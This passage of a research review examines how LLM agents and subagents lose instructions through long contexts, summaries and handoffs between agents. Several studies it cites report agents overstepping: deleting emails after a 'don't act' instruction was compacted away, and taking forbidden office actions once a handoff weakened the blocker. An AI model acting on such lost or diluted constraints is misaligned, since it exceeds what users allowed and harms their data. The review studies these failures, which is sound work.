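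Changing how a model represents position recovers some of the loss. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusts the position signal according to the question. On NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 17.2% to 29.1%. It also raised the score at 4,000 tokens, from 36.7% to 56.5%, so the model lost about half its accuracy between the two lengths with or without the change.

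### Instructions and corrections given earlier

A transcript also records how a request developed. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user reveals a task bit by bit. They split complete instructions into pieces, so that a problem about snowballs, for example, became five messages that separately gave the goal, the rate of production, the rate of melting, and so on. Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. When the same pieces arrived together as a list in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the splitting had removed little information.

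Consistency declined the most. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse on average, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew by 112%. Laban and Hayashi found that models guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it even after the user had supplied better information. The effect appeared in conversations of just two turns, so length wasn't the main cause.

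One variation of the experiment resembles a fork, in which a harness copies a transcript to a subagent and adds a clear task at the end. After the piecemeal conversation, the simulated user restated every requirement in a final message. GPT-4o scored 59.1% without this recap, 76.6% with it, and 90.9% when it received only the list of requirements. The recap recovered about half of the loss, although it contained everything the model needed. These 2025 results come from short conversations that often contained the model's own wrong answers, so the loss should be smaller when the copied conversation went well.

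Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis and attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, not to a lack of ability. They report that a method aimed at this gap reduces the drop considerably. If they are right, a better model won't necessarily solve the problem, and a subagent that reads the same incomplete messages may misread them in the same way.

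Standing rules raise a different difficulty because they have to affect every later step, not just one answer. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares rules that forbid something with rules that require something. As the conversation grew longer, Mistral Large 3, Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B kept starting their replies with a required status label but increasingly broke a rule against bullet points. A fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, followed both rules throughout. The added material was about 10,000 tokens of ordinary tool descriptions, with nothing designed to make the models misbehave.

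The user's warning about the customer database is a prohibition. If the pattern applies to it, a subagent could keep formatting its reports as instructed while becoming less likely to obey the warning, and the reports would show no sign of the problem.

Testing whether the model remembers the rule would not show whether it will follow it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes cases in which a constraint is still available to the model but no longer controls its actions. A subagent might answer correctly that the database is off limits until Friday and still run a command that changes it.

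The same concern arises in robotics. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes an agent that steers a robot arm over hundreds of steps in one conversation. By the time the arm nears an obstacle, the instruction to avoid it is tens of thousands of tokens back. The researchers argue that a stronger model would still risk missing the instruction, and they have separate software check each route before the arm moves.

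### Long agent transcripts

Tests with planted sentences and simulated chats are only a rough guide to how models handle agent transcripts, in which tool results, errors and decisions build on one another. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a 2025 finding that web agents' success rates fell from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history, even though the necessary information was still in the context. The review also describes coding agents that increasingly reread files and repeated failed tool calls as conversations grew.

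A subagent that receives a transcript has to make sense of work it didn't do. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests a similar skill by asking models to judge each step in another agent's transcript and find the first mistake. On the longest quarter of transcripts, accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower for judging individual steps and 10.8 to 21.7 points lower for finding the first mistake. Longer transcripts may come from harder tasks, so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The strongest models generally lost less accuracy than small open ones, and a Gemini model that reasoned before answering stayed fairly steady. Still, if the orchestrator made a wrong assumption at step 12, a fork may not identify that step as the source of the trouble, even though the step is in its context.

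*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its agents got worse as they took more steps, not as their context grew longer. Padding the context made no significant difference, while compressing it made results worse, apparently because the agent lost its own earlier reasoning. This is good evidence for copying a full transcript instead of a summary, at least where the extra text is harmless padding. It doesn't show what happens when the extra text is a misleading first draft, which is closer to the distractors that Chroma tested.

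### Is the problem disappearing?

Most of the older figures come from models that developers have since replaced, and degradation is probably shrinking with each generation. The clearest evidence comes from MRCR, a test that hides several similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to return the reply to one of them. In the eight-needle version, a model might have to return the third of eight poems on the same subject. MRCR still tests retrieval, but the similar requests and replies act as strong distractors.

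The table gives scores near a million tokens. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are OpenAI's own and cover inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. Those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from the website CodingFleet, and the rest from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, which attributes them to Anthropic. Companies may have run the test differently, so small gaps between their scores mean little.

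| Developer | Model | MRCR v2, eight needles, near 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% |

Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, so its score fell by less than four points near the top of the window. Willison commented in September 2026 that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long contexts. That seems fair for finding a particular passage, based on OpenAI's own measurements. A 150,000-token transcript is well below the lengths at which Astra lost any accuracy.

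Progress has not been steady, though. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half of what its predecessor did. CodingFleet calls this a trade-off in calibration rather than a loss of capability, but anyone who switched to the newer model for long transcripts would have got worse retrieval. OpenAI's table gives no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models, so it doesn't show whether other developers' latest models have caught up with Astra.

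Models score lower when they have to combine facts. According to CodingFleet, GPT-5.5 scored 96% at a million tokens on finding a single needle, 74.0% on MRCR and 45.4% on GraphWalks, which requires tracing connections through a large network. Part of the drop on GraphWalks comes from the task itself, because a longer input contains a bigger network. Opper, which resells access to AI models, lists an independent score of 81% for Astra on long-context reasoning. That is far below the near-perfect MRCR result, but the two tests differ too much for the gap to measure a decline.

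The evidence is weakest for old instructions. OpenAI reports that earlier models sometimes treated a user's new message as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints, and that Astra handles this better. But its only long-context results are from MRCR, which always ends with a question that directs the model to the relevant text. A subagent about to run a command on a database may have nothing in its context that directs it to check whether the user ever mentioned that database.

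There is reason to expect further improvement. *TrajLong* (2026) turns agent transcripts into training tasks, such as finding evidence and keeping track of what has changed, and reports that two Qwen3 models trained this way improved on both long-context and agent benchmarks. If lack of practice causes much of the degradation, developers can reduce it with this kind of training. But gains in the strongest models don't automatically carry over to the smaller models that some users choose for subagents. In tests published in November 2026, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000.

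A subagent that receives a whole transcript may therefore still not use all of it. If the orchestrator's model has stopped applying the warning about the database, a fork on the same model will probably fail to apply it too. The orchestrator could restate the warning in the task at the end of the copy, where models tend to use text more reliably. The recap experiment suggests that this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The orchestrator would also have to recognise which of the user's earlier remarks the subagent will need.

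## What is lost when the context is summarised for the next agent?

A subagent that isn't a fork usually starts from a text much shorter than the orchestrator's context. A model writes this text from the longer one, either as a brief or, during compaction, as a summary. The two are closely related. OpenAI's coding agent Codex compacts its context using a fixed prompt for a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). Many measurements of what summaries lose come from compaction. They are relevant to briefs too, though the writer of a brief has the advantage of knowing the next agent's task.

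### Why a summary can't add information

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what any summary can contain. It states that processing a text can't increase what the text reveals about something else. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies it to agents. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a task, *C* the full context, and *M* the message that one agent writes from *C* for another. *M* depends on *Y* only through *C*, so

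*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a subagent has to decide whether to change the customer database now or wait. Without further information, either choice is equally likely to be right, so the subagent has one bit of uncertainty. Reading the user's warning about Friday in the transcript removes that uncertainty, but a subagent given a summary with no trace of the warning still has the full bit and can only guess.

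*KVMem* (2026) argues that if a conversation with the warning and one without it produce the same summary, no model, however capable, can tell from the summary which conversation took place.

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the message keeps everything in the context that is relevant to the answer. A very short message can therefore be lossless for one purpose. For example, "Wait until Friday" is all the subagent needs for the decision about the database.

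The inequality describes what an ideal reader could learn. Real models use long inputs imperfectly, so a subagent may do better with a 5,000-token summary than with the 150,000-token transcript it summarises. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) defines a handoff tax as the part of a summary's effect on performance that the shorter context doesn't explain. The paper assumes that this tax is never negative, which may be too strict because a summary can state a conclusion that a reader of the transcript would have to work out again.

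### The summary comes before the question

A summary could keep exactly what its reader will need if its author knew the reader's questions in advance. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, model summarising without that knowledge as a game. A "condenser" reads the context and writes a message of limited length. An "interpreter" then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. They prove that the shortest adequate message is exactly as long as in one-way communication, a well-studied problem in which Alice holds the data, Bob holds the question, and Alice sends Bob a single message without hearing from him.

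How long the summary must be depends on the range of questions Bob might have to answer. Suppose a transcript contains the answers to 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions. If Alice knows which one Bob will need to answer, she only has to send one bit. If he may need to answer any of them and must always be correct, she has to send all 100 bits, although he will use only one.

An orchestrator writing a brief can rule out many questions because it knows the task, but it can't foresee everything that will come up during the work. For example, the task "fix the session timeout" doesn't indicate that the fix will need a new column in the customer database, so the warning about Friday looks irrelevant when the orchestrator writes the brief, even though it becomes critical an hour later.

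Tirmazi and colleagues also tested the compaction service that Anthropic offers to developers. They put 15,000 items in the context, specified that the summary would be used only to check whether a given item was among them, and then asked those questions. The answers were wrong almost as often as random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for such checks, made far fewer errors at the same size. A control experiment confirmed that the compaction caused the errors. Few agents need to remember 15,000 items, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary work. But it shows that a summary can be far from the best possible one even when the summariser knows what kind of question to expect.

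A harness that keeps the full record on disk could instead write a new summary for each question as it arises. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Most of the delay and much of the cost come from the summary's length. At the same prices and speed, a 5,000-token summary would take a little over a minute and cost about $8.25, or about $1.05 if the history were still in the prompt cache. That is too expensive for every step of a job but affordable for an occasional handoff.

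### How small losses add up

Suppose each detail survives a handoff with probability *p*, and each loss is independent of the others. The probability that *n* details all survive *k* handoffs is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* × *k* times. A survival rate of 0.9 gives these results:

| What has to survive | Probability |
|---|---|
| One detail, one handoff | 0.90 |
| One detail, three handoffs | 0.73 |
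| Five details, one handoff | 0.59 |
| Five details, three handoffs | 0.21 |

A subagent that needs five details would start without at least one of them about 40% of the time. After three handoffs, a task would reach the deepest layer of subagents that Claude Code allows by default.

The table assumes that each detail is lost independently, which is probably not true of real handoffs. A model that skips one paragraph of a conversation loses every detail in it. If losses cluster like this, all five details survive more often than the table suggests, but when some are lost, more tend to be lost together. The survival rate can also change from one handoff to the next. A detail that seemed important enough to keep once may be likely to survive again, or the next model may be more likely to drop it if the reason for it is already missing.

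*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 specific project constraints in an 88-turn conversation, then alternated between summarising it and adding more work. After one round, 91% of the constraints were still correct. After three rounds, only 46% were, whereas a constant rate of retention would have left 75%. The lost constraints included a client's veto on Redis (a data-storage program) and the choice of a deployment region to comply with European privacy law. The model carried on with default choices and didn't report any uncertainty about the lost constraints.

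*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts this kind of acceleration for memory systems that can't reread the original text, because errors in one summary also affect the next. Codex shows users a warning, quoted by Tirmazi and colleagues, that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested the cause of the loss directly, in chains of handoffs with six models from two providers. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared when the agents wrote each summary from the original record. An agent that compacts its own transcript can do this if the harness has kept the original. It is harder for nested subagents, because their briefs are summaries of summaries unless the harness gives them access to the orchestrator's transcript.

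### Omission, paraphrase and loss of force

Suppose the user wrote, "Don't touch the `customers_eu` database before Friday." A summary can fail to pass this on in several ways:

- *Omission*: the summary doesn't mention the database.
- *Paraphrase*: "Don't make database changes until later in the week." The rule is still a rule, but the exact name and day are gone.
- *Change of force*: "The user would prefer to leave `customers_eu` alone until Friday." The name and day are intact, but a requirement has become a preference.

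A subagent can't tell from a summary that something has been left out. A paraphrase can be just as hard to detect, because the subagent can't know that "later in the week" was originally a particular day. Exact values matter more to agents than to most human readers, because a command with a slightly wrong table name either fails or changes the wrong table.

Summaries tend to keep general points better than particulars. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found that after three rounds of compacting conversations, 62.0% of general knowledge remained, compared with 36.3% of corrections to a procedure and 31.5% of facts about specific events and decisions. The lost details included configuration values and the designs of programming interfaces.

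Keeping the original wording avoids the gradual distortion that paraphrasing causes, but it takes up more room. *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a method that keeps user directives and model outputs verbatim for two compaction windows and then discards them entirely.

A summary can also keep a fact and drop the rule that limits its use. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) studies this in handoffs between agents. For example, a user might tell a scheduling assistant that she has a hospital appointment on Tuesday and that her colleagues mustn't know. If the handoff mentions only the appointment, the next agent may well give it as the reason for moving a meeting. A check for factual errors would miss the problem, because every statement in the handoff is accurate.

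### When a requirement becomes advice

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines changes of force in detail. Each task is an invented office request with an unmet condition, called a blocker, that forbids a certain action. In one, a company wants to send a redacted summary to a vendor before a deadline but lacks the required security approval.

An episode has three stages:

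1. A reviewer with the full context identifies the blocker.
2. A generator writes a handoff, which includes a recommended action.
3. An executor, which sees the handoff but not the full policy, chooses from a fixed list of actions.

Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields: its stop status (whether it forbids the action), the missing prerequisite, the authority who can resolve it, and a safe fallback in the meantime. In the vendor example, the blocker records that nobody may send the summary yet, that security approval is missing, who can give that approval, and that the agent should request it. They count a blocker as deactivated if the handoff turns it into a caveat, defers it, or leaves out information needed to act on it. In their illustration, the handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that shouldn't get in the way of the deadline. The executor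 acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

The main experiment has 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode, so any later failure came from the handoff or the executor. The table gives the results for the controls and six of the ten altered conditions.

| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
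|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly (controls) | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened it but kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cited a similar case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Put an existing plan first | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to settle ("ownership deferral") | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |

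Compression over several hops damaged the most handoffs but led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. One likely reason is that deferral turns a firm duty into a check the executor may skip, whereas compression often just removes fields. With structured shortening, more than a quarter of the blockers were no longer effective, yet no executor did anything forbidden, so judging a system by its final actions can miss this kind of damage.

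A separate test compared degrees of compression, with 48 episodes for each. A light summary deactivated 25% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions. Sun and colleagues' "normal handoff" deactivated all of them, and the executor took the forbidden action in 54.2% of episodes. The normal handoff went through two simulated hops instead of one, but its format and wording may also have differed, so the test can't show which change caused the worse results.

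They then tested a repair by running each of 64 handoffs, most of them degraded, through two versions of the executor, before and after adding the four fields. Before the repair, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and took the forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, it recognised the blocker in 99.2% of runs and never took the forbidden action.

The stop status mattered most. Leaving it out of the repair lowered recognition to 40.6% and raised forbidden actions to 7.0%, while leaving out any other single field produced no forbidden actions. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, but adding only the missing prerequisite left them at 73.4%. Telling an agent that approval is missing evidently does little unless it is also told not to proceed.

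Eliminating forbidden actions didn't require replacing the handoff's recommended action with the safe fallback. The full repair made that replacement, so the executor may simply have followed the new recommendation in that case, but the repair that left out the fallback didn't, and it also eliminated forbidden actions.

Changing the executor's instructions worked almost as well. When Sun and colleagues asked the executor to check for visible authorisation, forbidden actions fell to 1.6%. The handoffs were still degraded, so another agent that read them later without the same instruction would still be at risk of taking forbidden actions.

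### How far the office experiment reaches

These percentages don't predict how often real subagents will ignore requirements. The tasks are synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions. Sun and colleagues designed most of the altered conditions to weaken a blocker, for example by adding a deadline or a false consensus. An ordinary orchestrator may have no such pressure in its context. In the multihop conditions, a single model response simulated the whole chain, so no separate agents passed the message along.

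Under its default instructions, the executor also had to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking. When a handoff turned a requirement into a caveat, the executor was therefore following its instructions by going ahead. The result with the authorisation instruction suggests that a more cautious agent might have stopped to check. The forbidden-action rates therefore depend heavily on this set-up, but the deactivation rates don't, because deactivation occurs before the executor sees anything.

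Some checks support the broader result. Five other models judged 240 of the handoffs without knowing which condition produced them. By majority vote, they judged that 1.6% of the preserved blockers had been deactivated, compared with 90.4% of those in altered or partly repaired handoffs. The pattern also appeared when the team ran the workflow in AutoGen and LangGraph, two frameworks for building multi-agent systems, though with only eight episodes per condition in each.

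Results varied widely by model. Across all conditions, including the controls, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning enabled, deactivated 64.8% of blockers and took the forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. GPT-5.4-mini deactivated 22.7% and never took the forbidden action. The experiment is strong evidence that a handoff can weaken a requirement while still mentioning it, and that restoring the requirement's force changes what the next agent does, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in normal use.

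### Why task scores can hide the loss

Studies of coding agents often find that compaction does little harm to the finished work. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries with a simpler method called observation masking. Masking replaces tool output, such as file contents and test logs, with a short placeholder once it is more than ten turns old, but keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions word for word. Tool output made up about 84% of an average turn in the paper's preliminary tests. For the summaries, a model summarised 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten intact.

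Masking and summaries were each compared with an unmanaged agent, which keeps its full history, on 500 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, using five model set-ups. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the unmanaged agent solved 53.4% of tasks at an average cost of $1.29. Masking solved 54.8% for $0.61 and summaries 53.8% for $0.64. Each solve rate has a margin of error of about four points, so those differences could be chance. The clearest exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, which solved 40.4% of tasks unmanaged, 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries.

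JetBrains Research's *Cutting Through the Noise* (2025), an article about the same study, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash ran about 15% longer with summaries than with masking. The article's explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that summaries may obscure signs that an agent should stop. For example, five failed attempts in a row are easy to notice in a transcript, but harder to notice once a summary has reduced them to "tried several approaches".

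The comparison is useful for handoffs because it separates content a subagent can often recover, by rereading a file or rerunning a test, from the orchestrator's reasons for a decision, which the subagent usually can't find anywhere else. However, both methods left the user's original request in the context, so the study couldn't measure whether summaries lose the user's instructions.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of compaction with newer models and much longer tasks. Agents reproduced machine-learning research, rebuilt software and trained small language models, with compaction triggered at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference to scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller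 window, scored 0.38 on reproducing research with the lowest threshold and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 or more.

GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote its summaries. The score dropped by the same amount when GPT-5.4 summarised its own work after its earlier reasoning was removed. Neither change hurt Opus 4.6, so a method that works for one model may not work for another.

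In the software task, the agents were also not allowed to copy the program they were rebuilding, use the internet or derive their code from the original. These three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, summaries omitted about one of the three after the first compaction and about two by the tenth, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Summaries by Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

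Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is stored. The agent's code remains on disk, so the agent can reread it after compaction, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost when the conversation is compacted. They found no evidence that losing the rules led agents to cheat. Agents that broke the rules started before the first compaction, and an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it.

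### Which user instructions disappear

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. They identified 269 constraints from the users and checked whether the next compaction summary contained them. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints overall, but dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change. The user's warning about the customer database belongs in the last group.

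Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in all 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

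The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those. It deleted emails in 28 (37%) of the 75 sessions where the summary left the instruction out. When the user restated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Keeping a constraint in the context helped a lot but didn't guarantee that the agent would obey it.

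Wang and colleagues then tested several compaction methods on conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and one on longer conversations. On average, only 17% of the constraints they inserted survived. The survival rate was much higher in short conversations, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one data set. Marking a constraint as important also helped, but not enough to make its survival reliable. With one compactor, the rate rose from 24.4% to 38.3%.

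This average is far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues found, but differences between the studies could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues used mostly small or open models, and they built many of their conversations by joining separate ones together, so the constraint often had nothing to do with what followed. The Claude Code users gave their instructions during the work. But the unnatural conversations can't be the whole explanation, because no method kept more than 28.6% when Wang and colleagues used 126 constraints that were already part of real programming tasks. For current coding agents, the Claude Code sessions are probably the better guide, though even there a single summary lost more than a third of the limits on what to change.

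One reason may be that most compactors treat all text alike. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested ten compaction strategies on 622 constraints from 50 agent configurations, and concluded that a compactor that can't tell which sentences are safety rules will shorten them as readily as the surrounding text. To catch such losses, one agent described in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, makes another model call after each summary to check whether critical information is missing.

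Wang and colleagues had more success when they separated listing the constraints from writing the summary. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, only the user's messages and had it list any lasting constraints, which they attached to the ordinary summary. The list contained more than 90% of the constraints. A small model can evidently recognise most constraints when that is its only task, but this one didn't have to judge which of them a particular subagent would need.

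## Can an orchestrator tell what its subagent needs to know?

Besides listing the user's constraints, an orchestrator writing a brief has to decide which of them, and which of its own findings, a particular subagent will need. To choose well, it has to write for a reader who has seen none of the conversation.

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which the brief is the subagent's only source of context. The paper reports that subagents given only a task tended to search aimlessly or look up facts the orchestrator had already confirmed. For instance, an orchestrator trying to identify a novelist might ask for "novelists who trained as engineers" and get back two it had already ruled out. The system therefore instructs the orchestrator to write each brief as if to a new collaborator. The brief must include the subtask, why it matters, what the investigation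 has established, what is still uncertain, and which approaches the orchestrator has already tried or ruled out.

Negative results are easy to forget in a brief because they aren't part of the task. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project that translates theory into proofs a computer can check. Its orchestrator can attach a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples, which could keep a subagent from trying to prove them.

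Lan and colleagues tested their instructions with the model DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. The model scored 47.7 without subagents, 50.0 with a delegation tool and a bare description of its inputs, and 57.7 with the full instructions. But the full instructions also encouraged the model to delegate more often and required subagents to cite their sources, so it is unclear how much of the 7.7-point gain over the bare description came from better briefs.

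### A test of who needs what

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a model can choose what to tell each subagent. Each of its 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six subagents and lists 7 to 13 pieces of information in shuffled order. The model under test acts as the orchestrator, with explicit instructions to give each subagent the information it needs for its job and nothing else.

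In one scenario, five agents solve mathematical optimisation problems. A theorist writes an analysis and a reviewer scores it, while a coder and a second reviewer do the same for a program. A dispatcher alternates between the two pairs. The criteria for judging the analysis belong in the first reviewer's brief but not in the theorist's. The instruction to report difficulties at the end of each turn belongs in every brief except the dispatcher's, because the dispatcher only receives those reports. An orchestrator that matched information to agents by topic would get both wrong.

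Every scenario also includes a distractor, such as advice on how to structure prompts, which is useful to a model writing briefs but not to any agent that will read them.

The benchmark presents each scenario in two formats. In the first, the model only lists which pieces of information each agent should get. In the second, it writes the briefs themselves. A model that does well on the first and badly on the second can work out what each agent needs but doesn't apply this when writing the briefs.

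To pass a scenario, a model has to get every brief exactly right, with nothing missing or extra. The 33 commercial models passed an average of 17.2% of scenarios across the two formats. GPT-5.5 did best at 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at 42.7%. Claude Fable 5 passed 31.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 13.9%.

These figures probably make the briefs look worse than they were, because a single mistake fails the whole scenario. A model that independently includes each of 15 required items 96% of the time will include all of them only 54% of the time, even before counting failures for including extra information.

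### Leaving out and putting in too much

A pass rate also combines two opposite errors: omission, where a subagent lacks something it needs, and oversharing, where it gets something it doesn't need. Omission matters most for the claim that subagents can have complete context. (A brief can also contain claims with no basis in the orchestrator's context, as *Lost in Delegation* (2026) notes.) The benchmark's more detailed results separate omission from oversharing, and the table shows them for seven of the models in the brief-writing format.

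| Model | Scenarios passed | Required information included | Share of included information that was required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.1% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.6% | 63.9% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.4% | 57.6% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.0% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 95.6% | 84.0% |

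GPT-5.4 left out less required information than any other model in the benchmark but still failed nearly every scenario, because it gave agents so much unnecessary information. GPT-5.5 left out slightly more than Opus 4.8 but passed almost seven times as often. Among the five models in the table that included more than 90% of the required information, oversharing explains most of the difference in pass rates. GPT-5.5 has no clear advantage over the other four if only missing context is considered.

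The two models with low coverage seem to have different problems. Sonnet 5 assigned 94.4% of the required information correctly in the first format, so it could apparently identify what each agent needed. Its briefs may have left some of that information out or expressed it in other words. The scoring program checks for at least 70% of the distinctive words and phrases in each required piece. Sun, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it can mark a good paraphrase as missing, though it matched human labels in 99.4% of 716 hand-checked cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro included about 64% of the required information in both formats. Paraphrasing can't explain that result, since the first format asks only for labels.

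The benchmark's best-known figure for oversharing is an average "overall leakage rate" of 217.9%. The rate is the number of times a model assigns an agent something the agent doesn't need, averaged over scenarios, so it can exceed 100%. In the first format, the models made about 2.2 such assignments per scenario. GPT-5.5's rate of 49.1% means it made about one for every two scenarios. Neither figure measures how often agents lacked information they needed.

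Giving every agent all the information would omit nothing, but it would fail every scenario because the test treats extra information as an error. A fork would fail for the same reason. In some cases extra information clearly is an error. If a coder receives the private tests that a reviewer will use, it can write code that passes them without solving the problem. Other cases are debatable. Many human managers would happily show a writer the criteria an editor will apply, but the test counts that as a leak.

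### The background that everyone needs

The strongest evidence of omission concerns background information that several agents on a team share. Sun, Ren and colleagues report how often 27 of the models failed to assign this information to an agent that needed it. The failure rate varied with the team's structure, from 12.1% to 38.7% for acting roles, which produce the work, and from 17.3% to 44.9% for reviewing roles. It was higher for reviewers than for actors in nine of the ten structures.

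The paper's explanation is that shared background is relevant to several roles, not just the one whose task looks most closely related. A reviewer's brief can contain detailed scoring criteria and still omit the project's purpose. The user's warning about the customer database could be left out in the same way, because it may apply to several subagents but isn't an obvious part of any subagent's task.

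Models also confused information that was similar in form. In one kind of team, two agents work on a plan in `PLAN.md` and two others on a solution in `SOLUTION.md`, and each pair has its own instructions for handling its file. The models left these instructions out of the right briefs 7.6% and 9.6% of the time, but gave them to the wrong agents 23.7% and 26.6% of the time. In some briefs, the instruction to read a file was inside that file, so an agent would see it only after reading the file.

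More deliberation didn't reliably help. When three smaller models first had to write out what each subagent needed and why, two passed less often and the third's pass rate didn't change. On a subset of 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% with medium reasoning effort and 53.3% with either low or high effort, a difference of only three scenarios. These tests are too small to rule out a benefit from more reasoning, but nothing in them suggests it is an easy fix.

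Sun, Ren and colleagues checked whether the right text was in the right place, but no subagent read these briefs, so the test doesn't show whether a subagent could do the job with them. The five authors wrote and checked the answer key themselves and did not measure whether outsiders would agree with it. The test is also easier than real delegation because the model chooses from a list of at most 13 items, while a real orchestrator has to find the relevant sentence in a transcript that may be thousands of times longer than the sentence.

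### How one field name disappeared

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) traces one detail from the orchestrator's instructions through the brief to the finished product. In the benchmark, a model must build an AI agent for a business. It interviews a simulated customer about the requirements, explores the business's data, writes the agent and submits it for testing on new cases. The seven tasks include checking contracts for policy violations, summarising customer calls and making slides.

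In the researchers' own harness, an orchestrator talks to the customer and passes the coding to a subagent through two free-text fields, one for the task and one for context. Each call starts a new conversation, although files from earlier calls remain in the workspace. The researchers tell the orchestrator to give clear, specific descriptions and include relevant context, and add that the subagent "handles implementation details". They don't tell it to copy technical specifications word for word.

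One such specification describes how documents reach the finished agent. Each attached document comes with three labelled fields, `file_type`, `file_name` and `file_data`, the last of which contains the document itself, encoded as text. The orchestrator has this specification in its standing instructions, but the subagent doesn't.

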